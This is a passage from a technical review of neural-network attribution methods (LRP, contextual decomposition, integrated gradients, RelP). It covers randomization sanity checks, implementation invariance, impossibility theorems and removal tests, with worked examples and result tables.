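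A neuron's score can include effects that pass through later neurons, and those effects are then counted again in the later neurons' scores. Blocking those paths avoids the double counting, but *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) points out that it also underrates neurons that work mainly through later blocks. That paper uses RelP only to select candidates, which it then tests by intervention. In Pythia-1B, both RelP and integrated gradients ranked all 18 neurons of the final circuit in their top 35, and the two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons.

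Li and Subramani found much less agreement. They compared RelP with EAP-IG, a method based on integrated gradients, on six tasks and five models. Each circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts. For the same task, only 23% of the components selected by either method were selected by both, and for neurons the figure was 16%. By the same measure, EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. This result is compatible with the earlier one if the methods agree on the few strongest neurons and diverge further down the ranking.

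Li and Subramani also tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks. With RelP, removing a task's own circuit of heads and blocks lowered accuracy by only 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. A circuit can therefore appear important to a task because every task needs its components, which seems to be the case for many feed-forward blocks. The difference was 26.8 points for neuron circuits, but on average only about 4.5% of the neurons selected for a prompt belonged to the task's shared circuit. On IOI, removing the neuron circuit did not change accuracy.

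### Scoring components without a second prompt

Matched pairs of prompts, which are easy to write for IOI, are hard to write for ordinary text. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, adapt CD for transformers to Indonesian sentiment classification without such pairs. Instead, they take each head's mean over ordinary texts, with equal numbers of positive, negative and neutral ones. They also replace the unsigned ratio with a signed score, which is the head's β for the correct label minus its average β for the other labels. A head that contributes more to the wrong labels, on average, than to the correct one therefore gets a negative score.

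After pruning, the circuits contained on average 63 of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2 1B and 53 of the 672 in the 3B model. The table compares each circuit with the same number of heads chosen at random from outside it. "Accuracy kept" is the share of the full model's accuracy that remains when only the selected heads are active, and "accuracy lost" is the share that disappears when only those heads are replaced by their means.

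| Model and heads | Accuracy kept (%) | Accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, circuit | 81.0 | 52.8 |
| 1B, random | 43.0 | 14.1 |
| 3B, circuit | 73.4 | 53.9 |
| 3B, random | 37.9 | 4.3 |

The comparison favours the circuits somewhat, because the pruning step kept heads according to these same two measures. "Accuracy kept" also doesn't subtract a baseline, so a circuit gets credit for correct guesses. In Buginese, one of four related languages the researchers tested, the 1B circuit kept 103% of the full model's accuracy. But the full model was right only 39% of the time on the test set, and guessing among the three labels would be right about 33% of the time.

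Replacing activations with zeros instead of means changes the ranking. In the 3B model, averaged over the five languages, keeping only the heads with CD scores near zero then preserved 69.9% of the accuracy, compared with 64.0% for keeping only the circuit. Removing the circuit still reduced accuracy more, by 16.0% compared with 5.6% for removing the near-zero heads. Nur'aini and colleagues treat this loss as the more informative measure here, because keeping the wrong heads can preserve accuracy if the removed ones were interfering.

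*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) also avoids the second prompt and scores all components with one forward and one backward pass. The method starts with the weights that turn the model's final activations into the chosen token's logit and carries them backwards through the network. A component's score is its output multiplied by the vector carried back to it. At each attention head, half of the signal goes to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. These default shares and the treatment of the softmax match AttnLRP's, so the method is close to LRP in another notation. The paper's main comparisons include neither AttnLRP nor RelP.

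Jantsch and colleagues compared their scores with activation patching for all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 IOI prompts. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The correlation between the full rankings was only 0.39. They attribute this to about 900 heads that have almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise. On a set of questions with long passages, their method took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371 seconds.

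They also restored components in order of their scores and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. On factual sentences their method did best by a wide margin. On IOI it averaged 86.9% of the original probability, compared with 93.1% for simply ranking attention heads by the size of their activations. The method did raise the probability above 140% of its original value after restoring a small fraction of the components, but restoring components that work against the answer then lowered it. Jantsch and colleagues note that explaining a logit rather than a probability misses components that help the correct answer by suppressing its competitors.

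## Do the attributions depend on what the network has learned?

At a minimum, a faithful attribution should change when the network's weights change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this requirement into a widely used test, which replaces the learned weights with random numbers and checks whether the heatmap changes. An edge detector would fail this test because it outlines the objects in a photograph without using any network. Yet the paper shows that an edge detector's output looks strikingly similar to some popular heatmaps.

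### Randomizing a network from the top

The main version of the test starts at the output layer and works down, randomizing one more layer at each step and comparing the new heatmap with the original. Another version randomizes a single layer and leaves the others as trained. Adebayo and colleagues ran both on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet that they randomized in 17 blocks, and on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

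The plain gradient changed, and so did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, reportedly did not change however much of the network was randomized. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that this was partly due to a bug in the code, which had kept the maps identical for the early layers. In their own tests, the maps still did not change when they randomized the last layer.

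With gradient × input and integrated gradients, a bird remained visible in the heatmap after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, but the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. The bird stays visible because both methods multiply by the input, and an image multiplied by random numbers still shows its outlines. The scores no longer distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it, which is easy to miss by eye. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP, but they point out that its ε rule is equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks without biases, so the result should carry over when ε is small.

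They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can reach over 95% accuracy on its training images by memorizing them, but it learns nothing about what distinguishes a 0 from other digits. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

### LRP rules that ignore later layers

Sixt and colleagues extended the test to LRP, using 200 images per network. When they randomized VGG-16 from the last layer down, deep Taylor decomposition and the positive-only rule (α = 1, β = 0) produced nearly the same maps even after this reached the convolutional layers. They compared the maps using structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Randomizing the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of the whole map, and they counted a flipped map as unchanged.

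Another test kept the trained network and compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The similarity was very close to 1 for the insensitive methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical, so they cannot explain why the network scored one animal higher than the other.

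They also replaced the relevance at a late layer with two unrelated lists of random numbers and propagated each back toward the input. The cosine similarity between the two results, which is 1 when they have the same pattern regardless of scale, rose to at least 0.99 for nearly every method with a modified backward pass. For the positive-only rule, it exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer network.

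### Why different starting points give the same map

Suppose we change the example network's output weights from 1 and 1 to −1 and 2, so that f = −h1 + 2 · h2. At the input (2, 1), the output rises from 4 to 5.

| Method | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights −1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Basic rule | (4, 0) | (2, 3) |
| γ rule, γ = 1 | (3.33, 0.67) | (3.03, 1.97) |
| Positive-only rule | (3, 1) | (3.33, 1.67) |

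Removing x2 used to have no effect, but now it lowers the output as much as removing x1 does. Under the basic rule, the attributions change a lot, and x2 even ranks first. Under the positive-only rule, x1's share only drops from 75% to 67%. No choice of output weights could lower it further, because h1 passes all its relevance to x1 and h2 passes two thirds.

Each additional layer narrows the range. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one third to the other neuron in that layer. Each layer then divides relevance according to the matrix with rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3).

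| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |

The two starting points assign all the relevance to opposite neurons, but the difference between them shrinks to a third of its size at each layer, so the results are hard to tell apart after three layers.

Passing relevance through several layers is equivalent to multiplying their matrices. Under the positive-only rule, no matrix has negative entries. Each column of the product is therefore a mixture of earlier columns with non-negative weights, and the columns become more alike. In the limit, they are all multiples of a single column, so the product has rank one. Any starting relevance then gives the same pattern, except for its overall size and sign.

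Sixt and colleagues prove this for infinite products of non-negative matrices, provided that the matrices approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. In their simulations, the products converged exponentially fast. Convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones because each neuron takes input from only a small patch, so relevance from distant parts of the image takes longer to mix.

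With the positive-only rule, the final pattern still depends on the image and on the weights of the lower layers, but the rule loses the information from the layers that distinguish a cat from a dog.

### Which rules escape

The basic rule allows negative messages, so the theorem does not apply to it. In ReLU networks it matches gradient × input, and its maps did not converge in the tests. Nor did those of DeepLIFT, which propagates differences between the activations and those on a reference input. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, its maps converged too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports that DeepLIFT is sensitive to randomization.

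With negative messages, convergence is no longer guaranteed, but it can still happen. The αβ rule still converged at its usual setting of α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50. Large enough values of α and β avoid convergence but produce noisy maps.

Using different rules in different layers, a common practice, helps only partly. With the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers, randomizing VGG-16 changed the maps, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole regions, while the detail within them stayed the same. On ResNet-50, mixing the rules did not solve the problem. Subtracting the map for the other classes makes the explanations more specific to one class, but both maps are still affected by convergence.

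Sixt and colleagues did not test the γ rule. The theorem doesn't cover this rule because it keeps negative contributions, but the rule approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows. In the example network, the γ rule with γ = 1 responds to the new output weights more than one of the basic and positive-only rules and less than the other.

### Does a bigger change mean a better explanation?

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped develop LRP, defend methods that do badly on the randomization test. They ran a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, blurring the 30 highest-scoring regions in each. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although the randomization test favours those three.

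Noise is one reason for the conflict. SSIM depends on how strongly two maps vary together, so unrelated maps score close to zero. A method that returned new random numbers on every run would therefore do extremely well on the randomization test while explaining nothing. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which lowers their similarity scores whether or not they depend on the weights in a useful way.

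Randomizing the upper layers also changes the network less than one might expect. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Large activations tend to remain influential as well. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two groups with the same number of activations, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the chance that the small activations outweigh a positive contribution from the large ones is at most about 3%.

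Skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the LRP map barely changed, but the new logits also remained clearly correlated with the old ones, so the map should have stayed similar. When they separated the relevance that passed through the skip connection from the relevance that passed through the random weights, only the latter changed much.

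They accept the test as a yes-or-no check but reject it as a way to rank methods that pass. This is a good argument against ranking by SSIM, but it doesn't explain the other results of Sixt and colleagues. Comparing two classes, or two random starting relevances, leaves every weight and activation unchanged, so preserved activations cannot explain why the positive-only rule gives two classes the same map. The rule's success on removal tests is also weak evidence for it. Most ImageNet photographs contain one main object, and blurring that object will usually hurt the prediction even if the map that located it could not distinguish between classes.

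Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can also mislead. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a good attribution method may highlight the digit for both a trained network and a random one. They designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images and trained one network to identify the added shape and another to read the digit. In another, they put two ImageNet photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps for the random network looked different.

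Guided backpropagation can therefore pass when the task allows it. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps from examples and did not test LRP. Their trained and random networks also differed in every layer, so a method that responded only to the lower layers could pass.

### Do the maps simply copy the input?

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer another explanation for the insensitivity, arguing that rules which filter out negative terms reconstruct the input. In a layer with random weights, the neurons' weight vectors point in all directions, and the neurons that fire are those whose vectors point roughly the same way as the input. Adding up only those vectors, with positive coefficients, gives a result that resembles the input. This can work as well with random weights as with learned ones, so the map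 stays recognizable after randomization.

The proof covers one large hidden layer. On VGG-16, the maps resembled the input more closely with random weights than with learned ones. For an image of a bird, the trained network's maps lost background details such as leaves but kept the bird's edges.

Zheng and colleagues present two experiments as evidence against the earlier explanations. In the first, setting most of the weights in the top layers to zero changed the maps much more than randomizing them did, although on their reading the convergence theory predicts no change. But the theorem doesn't apply to some matrices with zero or non-overlapping columns, and zeroing nearly all the weights can produce such matrices. In the second, they propagated relevance from only the largest 10% or only the smallest 10% of the non-zero activations. From the higher layers, both gave almost the same map.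 This is evidence against Binder and colleagues' emphasis on large activations, but it would also be expected under convergence to rank one. So the experiments don't rule out convergence, and both effects may be present.

### Repairing the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove the advantage that noise gives. Their smooth version of the test randomizes the network from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing it. Gradient methods then did worse, while the positive-only rule hardly changed. The largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes seems to account for only a small part of the gap.

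Their efficient version randomizes all the layers at once and avoids comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and calculates the entropy, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over the bins. The result is

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before.

A positive value means that the map became more disordered, as expected if it depended on the learned weights. But this measure doesn't account for where the scores are. The attributions (4, 0) and (0, 4) have the same entropy, so the measure would not change if all the relevance moved from one input to the other. Randomizing all the weights at once also cannot show whether the attributions depend on the later layers.

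Hedström and colleagues applied this version of the test to ten attribution methods, including the ε and positive-only rules. The ranking often differed from the original test's, and no method ranked first in every setting. In some settings, random scores ranked slightly above the ε rule, which is a reason to distrust the ranking. The attributions from all ten methods changed to some degree, so all ten pass the yes-or-no check.

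### Transformers and contextual decomposition

The convergence proof does not transfer directly to LRP for transformers. Transformer activations can be positive or negative, and the usual rules keep negative contributions, so the matrices can have negative entries. The maps might still converge, but there is little experimental evidence so far. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, extend LRP to image transformers that progressively merge neighbouring patches. They report that a randomization test confirmed that their maps depend on the learned weights and not just on the architecture. This result does not show how much the later layers matter.

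None of these studies tests CD. There is some reason to expect it to pass, because it multiplies β by the weights of every layer, including the last, and keeps their signs. In the example network, changing the output weights to −1 and 2 changes the scores under CD's ReLU rule from (4, 1) to (2, 2).

Singh and colleagues' experiment with students is the closest thing to a randomization test of CD, because the weaker network in it had partly shuffled weights. The students' success with CD on film reviews implies that the scores reflected some of the difference between the networks, but the researchers did not measure how much the scores changed or which layers were responsible.

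## Do attributions match the function the network computes?

An attribution should change when the network's function changes. Another possible requirement, called implementation invariance, is that two networks receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every possible input, even if their layers and weights differ.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give two reasons for this requirement in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. First, attribution means assigning credit or blame for the output to the inputs, and this definition doesn't refer to the steps in between. Second, networks often have more weights than they need, so training from different starting points may produce different weights that compute the same function. It would be undesirable for the scores to differ because of the starting point. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution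 Method* (2023) adds that scores that don't meet the requirement may carry information about the architecture. A lender who must give reasons for refusing a loan could then change those reasons by rewriting the network, without changing any decisions.

### One function, two networks

Sundararajan and colleagues show with a pair of small networks that LRP can violate the requirement:

A = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
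B = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The networks differ only in where they subtract the 1. When x1 is 1 or more, the same total reaches the final ReLU in both. When x1 is below 1, the totals differ, but neither is positive, so both networks output zero. At the input (3, 1), both output 1. The table gives the scores of x1 and x2, worked out by hand.

| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
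| Gradient × input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Basic rule, bias in the denominator | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Basic rule, bias left out | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| γ rule, γ = 1, bias in the denominator | (1.5, −0.25) | (1.6, −0.33) |
| Positive-only rule | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

Whether LRP fails therefore depends on the rule. The basic rule passes when it equals gradient × input, because gradients depend only on the function. With the bias left out, it fails because the output neuron in A divides its relevance between contributions of 3 and −1, while in B the subtraction has already happened and the contributions are 2 and −1.

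The positive-only rule passes here by luck. It fails on ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2), which equals x1 when the inputs cannot be negative. At (2, 1), the rule gives this network scores of (1.33, 0.67), although x2 has no effect on the output. A network that returns x1 directly would get (2, 0). Sarpong and Commey list LRP as invariant under "standard rules", which is too broad, since the γ rule and the positive-only rule are both standard and neither is invariant.

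Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure by the chain rule, which gives the same gradient whichever intermediate steps are used to compute it. LRP and DeepLIFT replace gradients with ratios of larger changes, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. However, the formula they print to illustrate this is an identity, because the intermediate terms cancel. The ratios multiply correctly in a chain of neurons with one input each. The problem arises when a neuron combines several inputs, as the output neurons of A and B do.

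### Merging normalization layers

A practical case of the same problem is batch normalization, a kind of layer common in image networks. Once training is over, it subtracts a fixed mean from each neuron's total, divides by a fixed spread, multiplies by a learned weight and adds a learned constant c. If s is the learned weight divided by the spread, one can build all this into the weights w and bias b of the layer before it:

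w_new = s · w
b_new = s · (b − mean) + c.

Merging a normalization layer into the layer before it doesn't change the function the network computes, but it may change the LRP scores. Suppose a neuron computes x2 − x1 and the normalization layer then adds 3. At the input (2, 1), the neuron outputs −1 and the normalization layer outputs 2. We apply the positive-only rule and treat the constant 3 as another input. If the layers stay separate, the constant is the only positive contribution to the output, so it gets all the relevance and x1 and x2 both score 0. If the layers are merged, the positive contributions are 1 from x2 and 3 from the constant, so x2 scores 0.5, a quarter of the output. If LRP instead passes relevance through the normalization layer unchanged, x2 scores 2.

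Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared merging batch normalization into a neighbouring layer with skipping it. They give formulas for merging normalization into the preceding layer when it comes before the activation function, and into the following layer when it comes after. On handwritten digits and small photographs, merging improved the heatmaps of convolutional networks. In fully connected networks with batch normalization, the heatmaps highlighted the whole centre of the image with either method, and the researchers called them unusable. They judged the heatmaps by eye, according to whether they marked what a person would mark, so their results concern plausibility rather than faithfulness.

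*Pruning by Explaining* (2019) uses LRP to decide which parts of a network to remove. It notes that the result may depend on the network's structure and that the best results may require rewriting the network first, which researchers call canonization. This is not simple in DenseNets, where a ReLU stands between the normalization layer and the weights it should merge with. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) solve this by swapping the ReLU and the normalization layer and giving the ReLU a new threshold. They report that canonization generally helped in all the architectures they tested, but that the size of the effect depended on which quality of the explanations they measured.

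With canonization, two networks that differ only in their normalization layers get the same scores. It doesn't change the scores of A and B, which have no such layers. A general method would need a standard form for every function a network can compute.

### The order of multiplication

The problem recurs in transformers, because attention multiplies activations by one another. AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the two factors of a product, and You and colleagues show that its attributions therefore depend on the order of multiplication. Their example is again the product x1·x2·x3, with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and output 24.

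| Method | (x1·x2)·x3 | x1·(x2·x3) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split at each product | (6, 6, 12) | (12, 6, 6) |
| Equal split among all three factors | (8, 8, 8) | (8, 8, 8) |
| All relevance to the last factor | (0, 0, 24) | (0, 0, 24) |
| Leave-one-out | (24, 24, 24) | (24, 24, 24) |

In the left column, x3 receives 12 and the product x1·x2 receives 12, which is split into 6 for x1 and 6 for x2. Gradient × input would give each factor 24. The equal split halves this once for every multiplication between the input and the output, so x1 scores 6 if it passes through two multiplications and 12 if it passes through one.

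Treating the expression as a single product of three factors removes the dependence on grouping, much as merging does for batch normalization. The third row resembles CP-LRP, which assigns all the relevance of an attention head to the values. It doesn't depend on the grouping either, but it assigns no relevance to two factors that matter just as much as the remaining one.

To test this in a trained network, You and colleagues needed a form of attention that allows its matrices to be multiplied in either order. Ordinary attention applies a softmax after multiplying queries by keys, so that product has to come first. Without the softmax, one can multiply queries by keys and then by values, or keys by values first. The researchers built both versions with the same weights and trained them on handwritten digits, where both reached 85% accuracy. They then correlated the two versions' attributions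 with each other and with leave-one-out scores, which they computed by setting one pixel at a time to zero.

| Method | Between versions | With leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |

The two AttnLRP maps have a correlation of 0.79, so they are similar but not the same, even though the networks compute the same function. Integrated gradients is perfectly invariant, yet it tends to rank pixels in the opposite order to their leave-one-out scores. An invariant method is therefore not necessarily faithful in the sense of predicting the effect of removing pixels.

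The experiment doesn't show how much the order of multiplication matters in ordinary transformers, where the softmax rules out this rearrangement. The claim by You and colleagues is only that standard attention may have the same fault.

### Agreement with leave-one-out in BERT

You et al. also compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on BERT, using single-sentence film reviews from SST and longer ones from IMDB. They suspected that AttnLRP's softmax rule causes errors. When all the attention logits are equal, the softmax still outputs equal positive weights, so relevance spreads evenly over tokens that may have no effect. The rule also relies on the slope of the softmax at the actual input, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a token entirely.

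The table shows the average correlation with leave-one-out scores and the gap between the two curves of a removal test (least relevant first minus most relevant first).

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
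| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has a slightly larger gap. On IMDB the correlations are practically equal, so only the SST results support the finding that CP-LRP approximates leave-one-out better.

Leave-one-out does worse than both LRP variants in the removal test, and on IMDB its gap is less than half of theirs. Part of the reason may be that the IMDB test deleted blocks of 16 tokens, while the leave-one-out scores came from deleting single tokens. In a long review, removing one word often changes little because other words carry the same information. A method can be good at ranking words for removal in bulk but poor at predicting the effect of removing each one alone, so one measure should not be used as a substitute for the other.

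The researchers then switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in only some of BERT's twelve layers. On SST, changing the last six raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than changing all twelve, while changing the first six raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well. Changing the first seven, eight or nine layers raised the correlation most, from 0.25 to 0.30, while changing only the last two lowered it to 0.20.

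It is also unclear whether the softmax rule is to blame. CP-LRP drops both that rule and the equal split between attention weights and values, so the comparison can't separate their effects, as You and colleagues partly acknowledge. The limits they list include the small range of models (a toy formula, linear attention and BERT) and of LRP rules. Masking tokens may also produce inputs unlike any the model saw in training, which would distort the leave-one-out scores. They offer no remedy, but suggest treating larger blocks of attention as single units.

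### Should the mechanism matter?

One can object to requiring invariance, because an attribution meant to explain how a network reached its output should differ between networks that reach the same output in different ways. Pahde and colleagues come close to this objection when they write that LRP takes a "message-passing point of view", which depends on the network's structure by design. But they then treat this dependence as a problem to fix.

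The multiplication example is a fair test of the objection because the two groupings are different mechanisms. One computes the intermediate value 2·3 = 6, and the other computes 3·4 = 12. An explanation of the mechanism should include that difference. The scores (6, 6, 12) depend on the grouping but don't describe it. They attribute twice as much of the output to x3 as to x1, and no experiment on the network supports this. With either grouping, setting x1 or x3 to zero reduces the output to zero, and doubling either one doubles the output.

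The objection is much stronger for scores of internal components. The intermediate value 6 exists in only one of the networks, so its score has no counterpart in the other. One can also test the score by changing that value and checking whether the output responds as predicted. It therefore seems reasonable to require input scores to be invariant if they are meant to measure how much each input matters, and to look for the mechanism in the scores of neurons and attention heads, which can be tested by intervention.

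### Is contextual decomposition invariant?

The work on implementation invariance described above covers LRP and not CD, but CD's rules are enough to determine whether it is invariant. In a ReLU network without biases or max-pooling, the version of CD that applies ReLU to β alone is invariant, because a group's score is the network's output with all other inputs set to zero.

This fails when networks have biases. In networks A and B, x2 scores 0 in both, but x1 scores 2.25 in A and 2 in B. The bias of −1 in A belongs to the output neuron, where it is split between x1 and x2 in the ratio 3 to 1. In B it belongs to a neuron that only x1 feeds, so all of it goes to x1.

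Even without biases, the averaging version can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function. Applying a ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so we can add a second ReLU after h1 in the example network without changing its function. Originally, x1 contributed 1.5 to h1 and x2 contributed −0.5. Averaging again at the extra ReLU changes these contributions to 1.25 and −0.25, and the final scores change from (3.5, 0.5), which are the Shapley values, to (3.25, 0.75). Each further ReLU halves x2's negative contribution, so the scores approach (3, 1), the same scores the positive-only rule gives.

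For x1·x2·x3, CD's original treatment of products gives the same scores in either grouping. It assigns every product of a chosen and an unchosen input to γ, so each input alone scores 0 and all three together score 24. These scores show that the output comes entirely from the interaction, but they can't be used to rank the inputs.

### What the scores cannot guarantee

Even a perfectly invariant attribution may reveal little about how the network would respond to a small change in an input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output on some baseline, such as a blank input. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input gets the score the method would give it for its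 own function alone. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete and linear.

Consider two models with a single input x, which is currently 2:

rising model: 0.5 · x
falling model: x − 2 · ReLU(x − 1.5)

Two networks with a single input x can both output 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0, yet respond in opposite ways to a small increase in x from 2, with one output rising and the other falling. With zero as the baseline, any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both networks, because its scores must sum to the change in output from the baseline. If x is a loan applicant's income, the score therefore doesn't show whether a higher income would help the application.

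The theorem generalizes this example to any two ways the output might respond to an input near its present value. If a test uses only the attribution to tell the two behaviours apart, its rates of correctly identifying each one, both taken in the worst case over models, add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The proof changes the model outside the neighbourhood of interest to give the attribution score any chosen value. The same method can also give different scores to models that behave identically near the input.

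The result requires a baseline that includes points outside the neighbourhood and a class of models rich enough to contain the bent functions, as ReLU networks of moderate size are. It is a worst-case result, so it leaves open whether attribution methods do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The tests did not include LRP or CD.

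Most LRP rules escape the theorem, though not always to their credit:

- The basic rule with the bias in the denominator is complete only in networks without biases, and those cannot form the bent functions. As gradient × input, it scores the rising model 1 and the falling model −2, so it does tell them apart.
- The ε rule loses relevance, so it isn't complete.
- The γ and αβ rules are not linear. If x1 adds 3 to an output and x2 subtracts 1, linearity requires (3, −1), but the positive-only rule gives (2, 0).
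- The basic rule with the bias left out comes closest. In a network with a separate branch for each input and no output at zero, it has both properties, and it scores the rising and falling models 1 each.

Escaping the theorem only means that this proof of unreliability does not apply. The proof needs the two properties only for models that are sums of one-input functions, and leave-one-out has both properties for those models. It also gives both models a score of 1, which correctly describes what happens when x becomes zero but not what happens when x becomes 2.1. The theorem is thus a warning against using a score for a question it wasn't designed to address. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but integrated gradients satisfies both requirements here, which is why the theorem applies to it.

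Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about small changes by running the model on changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model with a bounded rate of change responds to a ten-pixel watermark. The test would find over 90% of real cases and raise no false alarms.

Scores can also shift for reasons unrelated to the decision being explained. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers have repeatedly altered attributions while hardly changing the predictions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different inputs. Unlike networks A and B, such models compute different functions, so even an invariant method may rank their inputs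 differently.

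## What do removal tests and tests with known answers show?

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. To decide which method to trust, researchers either delete inputs and see how the output changes, or test the methods on a task where they already know which inputs matter.

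### The first large removal test

Samek and colleagues compared LRP with two older kinds of heatmap. Sensitivity maps show the magnitude of the gradient at each pixel. Deconvolution maps are made by sending the output backwards through the network's filters and dropping negative values at each ReLU. They used one network trained on ImageNet and another trained on MIT Places, a collection of scenes. They also tested the second network on SUN397, another scene collection. They ran their removal test, which overwrites image regions with random pixels, ten times on 5,040 images from each dataset.

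Deleting regions in LRP's order lowered the output most on all three datasets. Deconvolution came second, clearly ahead of a random order. The ε rule did slightly better than the αβ rule, though the researchers had tuned neither. On SUN397, the sensitivity maps did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues suspect that these images differ too much from the network's training data for its gradients to be meaningful.

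This is good evidence that LRP finds important regions better than gradient size does, but it doesn't show that the propagation rules are responsible. The comparison left out gradient × input, which the ε rule nearly reproduces in a ReLU network when ε is small. Some of LRP's advantage may come from multiplying by the pixel values and keeping the sign.

Samek and colleagues also compared the heatmaps' file sizes, reasoning that a good map highlights only what matters and so compresses well. On ImageNet, the average LRP file was 154 kilobytes, compared with 164 for deconvolution and 177 for sensitivity. However, a small file isn't evidence that a map is faithful, since a blank map would compress even better.

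### Lost evidence or strange pictures?

A photograph with squares of noise in it is unlike anything in the training data. The output may fall because the deleted regions held evidence, or because the network responds unpredictably to unfamiliar images.

To see the difference, suppose the example network has a third hidden neuron, h3 = ReLU(0.5 − x2), with an output weight of −8, and that x2 never fell below 0.5 in training. h3 is zero on all the training data, so the network behaves as before there and still outputs 4 at (2, 1). But setting x2 to zero now lowers the output to 0, while setting x1 to zero lowers it only to 1. A removal test would now favour a ranking with x2 first, because of a neuron that doesn't affect any normal prediction.

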